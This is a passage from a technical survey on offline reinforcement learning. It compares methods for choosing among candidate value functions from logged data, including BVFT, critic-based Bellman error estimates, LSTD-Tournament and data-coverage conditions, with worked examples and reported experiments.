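The theoretical value of w depends on C, which the evaluator doesn't know. Leaving the choice to the user would add another setting that can't be tuned from the log. Zhang and Jiang found a way to choose w based on the fact that the loss becomes the squared TD error at w = 0. There, the loss includes the full noise in the labels, which can only raise it. As the groups grow, the noise averages out and the loss falls, until the groups become so coarse that rounding errors raise it again. In a typical run on Acrobot, a simulated swinging-arm task, the losses of all ten candidates followed this U shape. Zhang and Jiang therefore compute the loss for a range of widths and keep the lowest value for each candidate.

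The rule has a known weakness when w is large enough to put everything in one group, because a constant function equal to the average reward divided by 1 − γ then has zero loss. Zhang and Jiang note that a penalty on large widths would prevent this, but they never saw it happen and left the penalty out.

A nearly constant candidate can also benefit from wide groups. In the log where 60 of 100 episodes went through A, putting all transitions in one group gives Q4 an average label of 5.25. Its values of 4.5 and 5 are close to this, so its loss is 0.56. The correct Q1 does best with narrow groups, where sampling noise leaves it a loss of 0.64, so the rule would select Q4. Excluding widths close to the full range of the candidates' values therefore seems prudent.

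### Experiments with discrete actions

Zhang and Jiang tested the method mainly on choosing policies, using the form of the loss for the optimal Q-function. They trained Q-networks with various architectures, learning rates and training lengths, then drew 10 or 15 of them at random and ranked them using 50,000 logged transitions. They repeated this 200 or 300 times on five Atari games and four simpler control tasks.

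BVFT almost always beat squared TD error by a wide margin. Unexpectedly, this was also true on CartPole and Pendulum, where squared TD error has no bias because the environments are deterministic. In a small taxi simulation where the exact Bellman error could be computed, BVFT was competitive with it and sometimes better. BVFT's advantage in ranking policies therefore can't come only from removing the noise term.

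Another simple rule, picking the candidate with the highest average predicted value, did as well as BVFT on Pendulum, LunarLander and Pong but failed badly on Acrobot and Seaquest. Choosing the width automatically performed almost the same as using the best fixed width chosen in hindsight.

On the Atari games, FQE ranked policies about as well as BVFT when it had a million transitions, but its performance fell sharply with less data. BVFT did almost as well with only 50,000. This is partly because FQE must learn a new value function for each policy from the selection data, whereas BVFT uses functions already trained on a separate million transitions. FQE was also tested with only one network design, the one that had produced the best policy on Asterix, and another design might have needed less data.

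### Continuous actions and the choice among FQE runs

The results were much weaker on three simulated robots with continuous actions: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. None of the methods without settings to tune, including variants of BVFT, consistently beat a random ranking. Algorithms for such tasks train a policy alongside a separate value function, called the critic. The policy often stabilizes long before the critic is accurate, which leaves BVFT with no good candidate to choose.

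Zhang and Jiang's version for policy evaluation, BVFT-PE, uses each policy's own average over next actions in the labels. Its loss is zero for an accurate value function, however bad the policy is, so they also tried subtracting a multiple of the candidate's average value. Neither version helped with the original critics. When they replaced the critics with value functions fitted by FQE on a million transitions, both versions ranked the policies well, but FQE's own estimates did too, so the improvement came from FQE.

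They then ran FQE with several settings for every policy and used BVFT-PE to choose among the resulting value functions, one policy at a time. This is the selection problem with a fixed target policy. BVFT-PE's input did not include which setting had produced each function. On all three robots, the chosen functions estimated the policies' returns more accurately than the best single FQE setting applied to every policy. This is good evidence that BVFT-PE can tune FQE, but the experiment covered only three deterministic simulators and candidates from a single method.

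Liu, Zhao and colleagues got a less favourable result when they tested BVFT on versions of Hopper with added noise, using 3,200 transitions. BVFT mostly performed the same as squared TD error. They suggest that the log was too small for meaningful groups. The arithmetic supports this, since a pair has more possible groups than there are transitions once each candidate has 57 levels (57² = 3,249).

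Liu, Zhao and colleagues regard grouping as one instance of a general approach. A method can compare two candidates if it can learn Q^π from a class with the right structure, assuming only that the class contains Q^π, because one can build such a class from the pair. Later tournaments still compare candidates in pairs but replace the groups with simpler classes that do not require a width.

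## Averaging the Bellman error against test functions

Regression and grouping both average the noisy labels first and square afterwards. A simpler way to remove the noise is to average the TD errors themselves. Choose a function g of the state and action, multiply the TD error δ of each logged transition by g(s, a), and average the products over the log. In the long run this gives

E_μ[g(s, a) · δ] = E_μ[g(s, a) · ε(s, a)],

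because g(s, a) is just a number once s and a are fixed, and the average of δ is then the Bellman error ε(s, a). The estimate is unbiased because nothing random is squared. Theorists call g a critic. (Some algorithms that learn policies use the same word for their value function, but from here on it always means a test function.)

The true Q-function has no Bellman error, so its average is zero for every critic. A selector can therefore score each candidate by the absolute value of its average and prefer low scores. The critic must depend only on s and a, because if it also depended on the next state, it would be correlated with the noise in δ and the bias would return.

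### A constant critic

The simplest critic is the constant 1, which gives the average Bellman error. In the earlier log, where 60 of 100 episodes went through A, Q1's TD error at s0 is −4.5 in those 60 episodes and +4.5 in the other 40, and it is zero at A and B. The average over all 200 transitions is −0.45, which is entirely noise. With 100 episodes the noise is typically about 0.2, and it halves when the log is four times as long. Q1's mean squared TD error stays at 10.125 however long the log is.

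In the long run, the average Bellman error is 0 for Q1, −0.5 for Q2 and 1.1 for Q3, so the selector returns Q1. But the average is also 0 for Q4, the candidate with values of 4.5 at s0 and 5 at both A and B, because its Bellman errors of −5 at A and +5 at B cancel. The selector therefore can't distinguish Q4 from Q1.

Q4 gives the correct return from s0, but cancellation can also hide an error in the return. In the earlier process with one state and two actions, the behaviour policy chooses each action half the time and the target policy always takes the first. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a candidate's value is 10 too high for the first action and 8 too high for the second. The next value is 10 too high, which makes the right side of the Bellman equation 9 too high for both actions. The Bellman errors are 10 − 9 = +1 and 8 − 9 = −1. They average to zero over the log, although the candidate overestimates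 the return by 10.

### The critic that gives the error in the return

Since the target policy never takes the second action, that action's Bellman error should not count. The density ratio d^π/μ gives each error the right weight. Using it as the critic turns the average over the log into an average over the target policy's occupancy, and the identity for the return becomes

J_f − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E_μ[(d^π/μ) · δ].

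In the two-action process, the ratio is 2 for the first action and 0 for the second. The weighted average is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, and multiplying by 10 gives the correct error. In the running example, the ratio is 0.2 at s0 and 0.18 at A and B. The ratio is nearly constant because the log comes from the target policy. This is why the constant critic ranked Q1, Q2 and Q3 correctly by their errors in the return.

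The evaluator does not know the density ratio. Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore use a whole class G of critics and give each candidate its worst result:

score(f) = max over g in G of |E_μ[g(s, a) · δ]|.

If G contains the density ratio, the error in a candidate's return is at most its score divided by 1 − γ. The bound also holds if the ratio is a weighted average of critics in G, because the ratio's average product is then the same weighted average of the critics' average products, and its absolute value can't exceed the largest of theirs.

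Uehara and colleagues' method, minimax Q-function learning, searches a class of Q-functions for the one with the lowest score, while a selector only has to compare the m candidates. In their test on CartPole with neural networks, minimax Q-function learning had the lowest error of the four methods compared.

This guarantee covers only the return. If G contained only the density ratio and the process never ended, a function equal to J(π) at every state and action would score zero, even if it were wrong almost everywhere. The finite-sample version of the bound also has a noise term proportional to the largest value any critic takes. When the target policy often visits states that are rare in the log, the density ratio is large there, so any class that contains it has a large noise term.

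### Recovering the mean squared Bellman error

With a rich enough class, the score equals the root mean squared Bellman error, which we write as ‖ε‖. Suppose every critic in the class has a mean square of at most 1 under μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|E_μ[g · ε]| ≤ √(E_μ[g²]) · ‖ε‖ ≤ ‖ε‖,

so no critic can give a result above ‖ε‖. Now take the normalised Bellman error, g* = ε/‖ε‖. Its mean square is exactly 1, and

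E_μ[g* · ε] = E_μ[ε²]/‖ε‖ = ‖ε‖.

If the class contains g*, the worst case is therefore exactly ‖ε‖.

Q2 has Bellman errors of 0 at s0, −3 at A and 1 at B, so ‖ε‖ is √2.5, or 1.58. Dividing the errors by ‖ε‖ gives normalised errors of 0, −1.90 and 0.63. Multiplying these by the Bellman errors and averaging gives ¼ × 5.69 + ¼ × 0.63 = 1.58, which equals ‖ε‖.

The evaluator doesn't need a second next state or an estimate of the candidate's image under the Bellman operator. But g* differs for each candidate and is built from that candidate's unknown Bellman error, so the evaluator has to choose a class of test functions that contains g* without knowing what g* is.

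### Small and rich classes

A small class of critics may fail to distinguish the candidates, while a richer one needs more data and computation, as van der Laan and colleagues point out. The two extremes are the constant critic alone and the class of all functions whose mean square over the log is at most 1. If no state-action pair occurs twice in the log, a critic in the larger class can be proportional to the TD error at every transition, and so fit the noise. The worst case is then the root mean squared TD error, which is the score that ranks Q2 above Q1.

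Uehara and colleagues explain why the squared Bellman error has long been hard to estimate. In large state spaces, it corresponds to a class of critics so rich that estimating it would require more logged data than is practical to collect.

Between these extremes, the number of critics matters much less than whether any of them detects the errors that the candidates actually make. If the evaluator fixes K bounded critics in advance, the averages for all m candidates are accurate to within the order of √(log(mK)/n), so using a thousand times as many critics requires only a little more data.

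### Kernel critics

For some infinite classes, one can write down the worst case without searching for it. A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are, for example by a bell curve in the distance between them. Each kernel defines a class of functions, smooth ones in the case of the bell curve, and a way to measure their size. If G contains all the functions in that class with size at most 1, then

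max over g in G of (E_μ[g · δ])² = E[δ · δ̃ · k((s, a), (s̃, ã))],

where the two TD errors δ and δ̃ come from two independent transitions, starting at (s, a) and (s̃, ã).

This formula resembles double sampling, but the kernel loss can pair transitions that start from similar states and actions, not just identical ones, and it gives more similar pairs more weight. It therefore works on a log without repeated states, as long as the Bellman error changes smoothly enough for the kernel to detect it.

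The width of the kernel determines how smooth the critics are. If k is 1 for every pair, the loss is the square of the average Bellman error. If k is 1 for two transitions from the same state and 0 otherwise, errors in different states cannot cancel. The table compares these two kernels in the running example.

| | Kernel that treats all states alike | Kernel that separates states | Mean squared Bellman error |
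|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Q3 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 2.02 |
| Q4 | 0 | 3.125 | 12.5 |

The narrower kernel detects Q4 and also reverses the order of Q2 and Q3. In a log without repeats, an extremely narrow kernel would match each transition only with itself. These self-pairs contain squared noise, and excluding them would leave nothing to average. The kernel width is therefore another setting to choose. Computation grows with the square of the log's length, to about ten million pairs for 3,200 transitions.

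Feng and colleagues proposed this loss in 2019 for learning value functions of states. According to Uehara and colleagues, the 2019 version could evaluate a policy only with data from the same policy, and its justification was purely in terms of kernels. Interpreting the critics as density ratios extends the loss to data from other policies and provides the bound on the return.

### Fitting the critic to the data

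The evaluator can also train a critic for each candidate. In *Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Miyaguchi (2026) divides the average of g · δ by a measure of the critic's size based on its mean square, but never by less than 1. Without this limit, a tiny critic could turn a little noise into a very large ratio. The limit adds no bias, because one can rescale the best critic until its mean square is 1, so the maximum over all critics is still the root mean squared Bellman error.

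The evaluator can search for the best critic with ordinary training and use held-out data to choose the training settings. No critic's true result can exceed ‖ε‖, so among critics trained in different ways, the one with the highest held-out result is probably the closest to g*. The evaluator can tune the critic separately for each candidate, much as they use held-out loss to tune the second regression. This approach also has the same weakness, because the evaluator cannot tell how far the best critic falls short of g*, and a candidate whose errors are hard to detect looks better than it is.

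With high probability, the error in the selected candidate's return is at most the sum of three terms: a constant times the smallest root mean squared Bellman error among the candidates, a term that depends on how well the best available critic settings work, and a term that shrinks like 1/√n. Miyaguchi tested the method on FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery moves, using expert, medium and random target policies. The selected Q-function's error stayed close to that of the best candidate. This was a proof of concept, and good critics are easy to find on a small grid.

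Biswas and colleagues learn a value function V(s) from state features φ(s). Their critics are linear combinations of φ(s) and predictions of the features one and two steps later. The predictions come from neural networks that are trained on a separate part of the log and then held fixed, so each critic depends only on the current state.

Including predicted features brings the class close to containing the normalised Bellman error when V is linear in φ and the two policies are the same. The expected value of V one step later is then linear in the expected features one step later, so the Bellman error is a combination of current features, predicted features and expected rewards. But the predictions follow the behaviour policy. Biswas, Li and Zhu warn that if the target policy is very different, the critics may test directions that matter little for that policy, and that with any restricted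 class, small averages do not guarantee a small value error.

These critics test the mixture of one-step and two-step Bellman errors mentioned at the start, which gives weight α to the two-step version. The two-step Bellman operator applies T^π twice, so it compares V(s) with two steps of reward plus γ² times the value of the state after that. If the largest mixed error is c, the largest value error is at most

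c/((1 − γ)(1 + αγ)).

At γ = 0.9, the multiplier of c falls from 10 at α = 0 to about 5.3 at α = 1. The earlier process with two states that lead to each other shows why. A candidate that is too high by 1 in both states has a one-step Bellman error of 0.1, while one that is too high by 1 in one state and too low by 1 in the other has one-step errors of size 1.9. The two candidates have equally large value errors, and the two-step error is 0.19 in size for both.

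But the two-step error is noisier than the one-step error, because correcting for the behaviour policy's actions takes a product of two importance ratios instead of one. If each ratio can be as large as 2, the product can reach 4. The experiments described earlier showed that no value of α is best everywhere, so α remains a setting that the log does not determine.

### From a linear system to a tournament

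All these methods leave the evaluator to choose a critic class, or at least the kind of model that produces one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid this choice in LSTD-Tournament, which uses the candidates themselves as critics. They derive it from LSTDQ, a method from 2003 that learns a Q-function as a weighted sum of given features φ₁, …, φ_d:

f(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

LSTDQ chooses the weights so that each feature, used as a critic, gives an average of zero. This produces d linear equations for the d unknown weights, which we can write as Aθ = b, with

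A_kl = E_μ[φ_k(s, a) · (φ_l(s, a) − γφ_l(s′, π))] and b_k = E_μ[φ_k(s, a) · r].

If the true Q-function is a weighted sum of the features, its weights solve these equations, because its average Bellman error is zero for every critic. If A is invertible, these weights are the only solution. Uehara and colleagues show that minimax Q-function learning gives the same solution when the Q-functions and the critics are linear in the same features.

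Useful features are normally hard to find. With two candidates, one of them correct, we can simply take the candidates as the two features. The correct weights are then (1, 0) or (0, 1), and we only have to check which pair solves the equations. For Q1 and Q2 in the running example, the equations are

25θ₁ + 17.5θ₂ = 25,
17.5θ₁ + 12.5θ₂ = 17.5.

The weights (1, 0), for Q1, solve both equations exactly. The weights (0, 1), for Q2, make the left sides 17.5 and 12.5, so they miss by −7.5 and −5. These misses are also the averages of Q2's TD error with Q1 and Q2 as critics. In general, candidate Qᵢ misses the equations for the pair Qᵢ and Qⱼ by E_μ[Qᵢ · δᵢ] and E_μ[Qⱼ · δᵢ], where δᵢ is Qᵢ's TD error.

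As in BVFT, each candidate meets all the others and keeps its worst result. The score is

score(Qᵢ) = max over k of |E_μ[Qₖ(s, a) · (Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π))]|,

and the selector returns the candidate with the lowest score, computed from averages over the log.

| Candidate | Average with critic Q1 | With critic Q2 | With critic Q3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
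| Q2 | −7.5 | −5 | −8.5 | 8.5 |
| Q3 | 5.45 | 4.36 | 7.65 | 7.65 |

The critics only need to separate the correct candidate from the wrong ones, not detect every possible violation of the Bellman equation. Q4 again passes when it is the only critic, with an average of zero, but with Q1 as critic the average is −12.5.

On the log where 60 episodes go through A, the scores of Q1, Q2 and Q3 are 2.9, 12.2 and 5.7, so the selector still returns Q1. It returns Q1 whenever between 37 and 65 of 100 episodes go through A, which happens in more than 99% of such logs.

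LSTD-Tournament fits no models and needs little computation. With 15 candidates and 3,200 transitions, it multiplies 720,000 pairs of numbers and averages the results. It can also use candidates whose values are noisy estimates, such as averages of simulated returns. Because each product contains the TD error only once, noise in the values averages out over the log, even with one simulated return per value. This fails when a candidate acts as its own critic, because the same simulated returns enter the product twice and their noise is squared. Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid this by splitting the simulated returns into two independent sets. Their main experiments used 128 simulated returns per value because the noise still matters in a short log.

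### How much data the guarantee requires

Suppose that the true Q-function is one of the m candidates and that no value exceeds V. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the error in the selected candidate's return is at most

max over i of 24V³/σ_min(Aᵢ) · √(log(8m/p)/n),

where i runs over the wrong candidates. Aᵢ is the matrix from the linear equations for Qᵢ paired with the true Q-function. Its smallest singular value, σ_min(Aᵢ), is the shortest length that Aᵢθ can have when θ has length 1.

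The proof first shows that a small score implies a small value error. If the weights θ leave a residual Aθ − b in the equations, they differ from the correct weights by A⁻¹(Aθ − b), which is at most 1/σ_min times as long as the residual. Multiplying by the features, whose values are at most V, bounds the value error at every state and action. The proof then shows that all the relevant averages can be estimated from the log to within a constant times V²√(log(m/p)/n). The true Q-function's score is zero apart from this estimation error, so the selected candidate's score can't be much larger. Multiplying the V² in this error by the V from the features gives the factor V³.

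The number of transitions needed for an error of at most η grows like 1/η², compared with 1/η⁴ for BVFT. The improvement comes from not using groups.

The singular value can be very small even for candidates that are easy to tell apart. In the running example, it is 0.45 for Q3 and only 0.17 for Q2. Q2 is roughly 0.7 times Q1, so some combinations of the two nearly vanish. With V = 12, the bound requires about 1.5 × 10¹² transitions to guarantee an error below 0.5 with 95% confidence, yet 100 episodes are almost always enough to pick Q1. The bound shows how the error shrinks as the log grows, but it isn't useful for deciding how long a log to collect.

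If a singular value is zero, the equations have more than one solution, and a wrong candidate may also score zero. This can happen because the candidates are nearly identical or nearly multiples of each other, or because of what the log contains. The matrix is an average over the data distribution, so the condition on σ_min replaces the density ratio as the coverage requirement.

### Putting the critics on the same scale

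The basic score depends on the scale of the critics. If one candidate has diverged to values in the thousands and serves as a critic, every candidate's worst case tends to come from that critic, including its noise, and the other critics have little effect on the scores.

One remedy is to divide each candidate by its standard deviation over the data before using it as a critic. The version in the main experiments goes further and replaces the second feature with a difference:

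φ = [Qᵢ/cᵢ, (Qⱼ − Qᵢ)/cⱼᵢ],

where cᵢ and cⱼᵢ are the standard deviations of Qᵢ and Qⱼ − Qᵢ. The correct candidate still solves the equations, because any weighted sum of Qᵢ and Qⱼ is also a weighted sum of these two features. Liu, Zhao and colleagues chose the difference because earlier work had found it numerically better behaved. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the designers prove no finite-sample guarantee for this version.

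In the running example, the critic for Q1 and Q3 is undefined, because Q3 is exactly 2 higher than Q1 in every state and the standard deviation of their difference is therefore zero. If we skip this comparison, the scores are 0 for Q1, 2.47 for Q2 and 2.32 for Q3, and the selector still returns Q1. An implementation needs a rule for such pairs, such as a minimum standard deviation. Learned candidates will rarely differ by an exact constant, but they can come close, because the one-step Bellman equation penalises a constant excess less than any other kind of value error.

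## What the logged data must cover

Suppose the running example's log is missing every transition out of A. It still includes transitions from s0 to A, but not the reward of 10 that follows. One candidate has the values (9, 20, 0) at s0, A and B. The right side of the Bellman equation is 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 0) = 9 at s0 and 0 at B, so the candidate satisfies the equation at every state that has logged transitions out of it. But it estimates the return as 9, when the true return is 4.5.

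Any other value x at A, paired with 0.45x at s0, would fit the data equally well, so the estimate could be any number. Fujimoto and colleagues described this missing-transition problem, and none of the selectors so far solves it. The candidate's Bellman error is zero wherever there are data, so using a second regression, a grouping of states or a critic will not reveal a problem. More data with the same gap would leave the candidate tied with Q1.

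Every guarantee for a selector assumes that the logged data has some form of coverage. Some forms are stricter than others, and the weaker ones are not enough for a guarantee.

### Five conditions

The simplest condition, one-step coverage, requires that in each state the target policy's probability of taking an action be at most C_A times the behaviour policy's. Importance sampling relies on this condition. Jiang and Xie note that C_A can be infinite if the behaviour policy lacks randomness, and that it is at most the number of actions if the behaviour policy chooses uniformly at random.

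With one-step coverage, the log includes the states the target policy reaches, but some of them may be extremely rare. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) uses this condition by starting the target policy from the logged states. If the log is one long, stationary run, the behaviour policy sometimes takes each of the target policy's actions in those states, so the log also includes the states that follow, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. But the ratio of how often the target policy visits a state to how often the log does can grow by a factor of C_A at each step. For example, in a corridor of 20 states where one action moves forward and the other ends the episode, a behaviour policy that picks at random has C_A = 2. Only about one in 524,000 of its episodes reaches the last state, while a policy that always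 moves forward reaches it every time.

The density ratio d^π/μ measures this accumulated mismatch. Many guarantees require its maximum to be finite. The coverage bound derived earlier uses only its average under the target policy, which is never larger than the maximum and can be much smaller. For example, the target policy might spend a thousandth of its time in a state that appears a thousand times less often in the log. If the ratio is about 1 elsewhere, the maximum is 1,000 and the average is about 2.

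Even the average ratio guards against every conceivable pattern of Bellman errors, whereas a selector faces only the patterns of its m candidates. Jiang and Xie describe a narrower measure:

max over f of (E_{d^π}[ε_f])² / E_μ[ε_f²],

where ε_f is the Bellman error of f. For Q2 and Q3 in the running example this is 0.0198, compared with an average density ratio of 0.0362. The bound on Q3's error then falls from 2.70 to 2.0, which is its actual error. This measure protects only the estimate of the return. If the values themselves must be accurate, the square in the numerator has to go inside the average, so that errors of opposite sign no longer cancel.

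BVFT's condition is the strictest, since it applies even to transitions out of states that no policy can reach. It implies a bounded density ratio for every policy. Xie and Jiang show that such a bound implies a third, weaker condition, which only limits how much larger the mean squared difference between two candidates can be on the states and actions a policy visits than on the logged data.

The smallest singular value of the LSTD matrix, σ_min, doesn't fit into this order. A log can have perfect coverage and a σ_min of zero. With the complete log, for example, the candidate (9, 20, 0) is exactly twice Q1, so the matrix for the pair is singular and the guarantee is empty. The tournament itself has no trouble with this pair, since it scores Q1 at 0 and the other at 50. (Another tournament, by van der Laan and colleagues, uses differences between candidates as critics. Its guarantee replaces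 the condition on the matrix with one that can hold even when two candidates are nearly multiples of each other.)

Conversely, σ_min can be positive when the density ratio is infinite. If we split A into two states with the same reward and delete only the transitions out of one of them, the density ratio is infinite because the target policy visits a state that the log lacks. But Q1 and Q3 each give the two states the same value, so the transitions out of the remaining state still test both functions, and their matrix stays invertible.

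| Condition | What has to be bounded | Can the evaluator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step coverage | Target policy's action probability relative to the behaviour policy's | Yes, in logged states, if the behaviour policy is known |
| Maximum density ratio | Largest value of d^π/μ | No, because d^π is unknown |
| Average density ratio | Average of d^π/μ under the target policy | No, for the same reason |
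| BVFT's condition | Each transition probability relative to the next state's share of the log | No, because the transition probabilities are unknown |
| LSTD matrix | 1/σ_min for each wrong candidate paired with the true one | Partly: the log gives an estimate for every pair, but not which pairs include the true Q-function |

### One measure for linear methods

LSTDQ, the method behind LSTD-Tournament, needs only realizability, meaning that the true Q-function must be a weighted sum of the given features. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1/σ_min is a poor measure of coverage for LSTDQ. Multiplying the features by a constant changes σ_min without changing the problem, and σ_min does not depend on the starting states. Also, nobody had explained what makes 1/σ_min large or small, except when the data come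 from the target policy.

Their replacement, feature-dynamics coverage, is

C_φ = (1 − γ)² · φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀,

where φ₀ is the average feature vector at the start under the target policy, A is the LSTD matrix and Σ = E_μ[φφᵀ]. The formula becomes easier to read through the function

w(s, a) = (1 − γ) · φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(s, a).

This is a weighted sum of the features, and for every Q-function f that is also such a sum,

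J_f − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E_μ[w · ε_f].

So w can replace the density ratio, but only for functions that the features can express. C_φ is the average of w² over the data.

With Q1 and Q2 as the two features in the running example, w = −0.108 × Q1 + 0.18 × Q2. This gives 0.162 at s0 and 0.18 at A and B, close to the true density ratios of 0.2, 0.18 and 0.18. C_φ is 0.0293, slightly below the average density ratio of 0.0362, whereas 1/σ_min is about 6. The averages that LSTD-Tournament computes for Q2 were −7.5 with Q1 as critic and −5 with Q2 as critic. Combining them with the same weights gives Q2's exact error, 10 × (−0.108 × (−7.5) + 0.18 × (−5)) = −0.9, which means Q2 underestimates the return by 0.9.

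Amortila and colleagues prove that LSTDQ's error in the return is, with probability at least 1 − p, of order

V/(1 − γ) · √(C_φ · log(1/p)/n),

plus a term that shrinks faster. They interpret C_φ as coverage in a compressed version of the process, which keeps only the features and predicts the next feature vector from the current one by linear regression. Several older measures are special cases:

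- If every state-action pair has its own feature, the compressed process is the real one, and C_φ is the average density ratio.
- If the features mark groups of states, it is the average density ratio in a process that jumps within groups, like the one behind BVFT. Amortila and colleagues cite Jia and colleagues (2024) among those who had already measured coverage this way.
- If the weighted sums of the features are Bellman complete, linear prediction of the next features is exact, and the log only has to cover the target policy's average feature vector.

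Without completeness, the compressed process can diverge from the real one. Its feature vectors can even grow without limit, which the real averages never do. A log that covers the target policy well in the ordinary sense may therefore work poorly for LSTDQ.

Unlike the density ratio, C_φ can be computed. A second theorem uses the version of C_φ estimated from the log and has no hidden dependence on σ_min, but it includes a factor that grows with the number of features, which is two for a pair of candidates. Rescaling or recombining the features leaves C_φ unchanged, so similarity between two candidates doesn't by itself inflate it. However, both theorems apply to the function LSTDQ fits, not to the winner of a tournament, and both assume realizability, which can't be confirmed from the log.

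### Good features are not enough

In ordinary linear regression, a sample that covers every direction of the feature space well is enough to learn the weights. Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in 2020 that such coverage is not enough for off-policy evaluation. Even when the true Q-function is linear in known features and the log covers all directions about equally, evaluation can require an exponential number of transitions. It has to extrapolate from the logged actions to the target policy's actions, and the errors can multiply from step to step.

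Their hard examples have few states, so a log spread evenly over all state-action pairs would make them easy. Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, therefore studied the best possible log. An oracle that knows the class of processes, but not which one it faces, picks the state-action pairs to record. The evaluator then sees the exact reward and transition probabilities at each pair, as if it had infinite data there. In the worst case the oracle still has to record about (1/(1 − γ))^d pairs, where d is the number of features, or ten billion pairs when γ = 0.9 and d = 10.

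This happens because a logged transition gives only the difference between the value at its feature vector φ and the discounted value at the next feature vector φ′, so the evaluator learns about the weights only along φ − γφ′. For example, if there is one feature with unknown weight θ, and a state with feature 0.9 leads to a state with feature 1 with no reward, then at γ = 0.9 the Bellman equation is 0.9θ = 0.9θ, which holds for every θ. The log without A fails in the same way if Q1 is the only feature. In Zanette's processes, the pairs that would determine the missing weight lie in a tiny region of the feature space, whose location differs from one process to the next. An algorithm that can choose each query after seeing the previous answers finds this region easily, but a log fixed in advance has to cover every place where it might be.

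### Bounded density ratios are not enough either

Zanette's result leaves open whether a bounded density ratio and realizability are together sufficient, because no log achieves a bounded ratio in those processes. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that they are not, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their construction has two actions and two candidate functions. The true Q-function of every policy is one of the two candidates, and no policy's density ratio exceeds 16. Any algorithm still needs on the order of S^(1/3) transitions, where S is the number of states. With 10¹⁸ states, that is about a million transitions. The theorem is stated for learning a policy, but the construction extends to evaluation.

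The difficulty comes from data that makes the evaluation worse. Xie and Jiang had already found an example with BVFT. An action in the starting state gives a reward of 1 and nothing more. An unreachable state U also gives a reward of 1, then leads to V, which is worth 0 but has no transitions in the log. The action and U have the same true value, so BVFT may put them in one group, where U has twice as many transitions as the action. A wrong candidate that values both at 7 and V at 10 passes the test, because the average label is (1 + 2 × (1 + 0.9 × 10))/3 = 7. The candidate's value for V, which the log cannot check, has affected the test of its value for the starting state. If we delete the transitions from U, the candidate fails.

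Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage and show that no method can always avoid it. Two processes illustrate the idea. In both, the start leads to a middle state. There are a huge number of middle states, but only some are reachable, and nobody knows which. Each middle state leads to X, Y or Z, where the process gives a reward and ends. The reward is 10 at X and 0 at Z. Only unreachable states lead to Y, so Y can be missing from the log without making any density ratio infinite.

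| | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Reachable states lead to | X half the time, otherwise Z | X always |
| Unreachable states lead to | Y three quarters of the time, otherwise Z | Y half the time, otherwise Z |
| Reward at Y (never logged) | 6.67 | 20 |
| True value of every middle state (γ = 0.9) | 4.5 | 9 |

In both processes, a quarter of the logged transitions from middle states go to X, and three eighths each go to Y and Z. One candidate gives every middle state a value of 4.5, and the other gives 9. In process 1, the second candidate's Bellman error is +4.5 at reachable states and −4.5 at unreachable ones, and the two cancel in any average that mixes them. An evaluator who knew which states were reachable could ignore the others and see how often the reachable ones lead to X. To learn which states are reachable, the evaluator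 would need to see the same middle state at least twice, for example once as the state after the start and once as the state before X. This hardly ever happens if there are vastly more states than transitions.

Logs collected by running policies can't contain unreachable states, and Foster and colleagues have a second theorem for this case. It shows that the number of transitions must be at least of the order of the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C bounds the density ratio. The over-coverage here is milder and consists of many states that policies reach at some time steps but not at others. The bound is weaker when coverage is good. The second term is only 4 at C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, and reaches a million at C = 640.

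These results are consistent with BVFT's guarantee, which assumes more about the log. In the example above, unreachable states lead to Y at least half the time, so BVFT's condition requires Y to have a substantial share of the data, and a single record of its reward would identify the correct candidate. Coverage of feature directions is the weakest condition and can require exponentially many transitions. Bounded density ratios are a stronger condition but still fail when there are very many states. Bounded transition ratios are the strongest of the three and suffice.

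Useful conditions may exist between the last two, but they are hard to state. Xie and Jiang construct a log that comes from a real policy and has bounded density ratios. In this log, the share of a certain state shrinks like p^t with the time step t, while BVFT's averaged process reaches that state with probability proportional to (2p)^t, so the ratio between the two grows about a million-fold in 20 steps. Their proof fails for this log, though the method may still work.

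Another option is to assume more about the functions instead of the data. Van der Laan and Kallus weight each regression in FQE by an estimated density ratio. With the right weights, the Bellman operator and the regression work in the same norm, and each round brings the fitted function closer to its limit. Under coverage, it is then enough for one function class to contain Q^π and another to contain the density ratio, without Bellman completeness, though the evaluator has to choose that second class.

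### Choosing among policies

These lower bounds also apply to policy selection, through the reduction described at the start. For example, if a policy's return is 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, choosing between the policy and known rewards of 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375 in turn narrows the return to between 4.375 and 5. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* uses this reduction to show that, with A actions and H steps, any sound method needs on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes in the worst case, whatever the behaviour policy. With two actions and 21 steps, A^(H−1) alone is about a million.

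Selecting policies by Bellman error also needs extra coverage. FQE needs data on what each candidate policy would do. When the candidates approximate the optimal Q-function, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also require the log to cover an optimal policy. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while the other leads to a state that gives a reward of 10 but has no transitions in the log. A candidate that assigns this state a value of 0 satisfies the Bellman equation on all the data, and the log fully covers its greedy policy, which takes the first action. The candidate's error is in the state that the optimal policy would reach. Policy evaluation would need data from that state only if the target policy reached it.

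### What an evaluator can inspect

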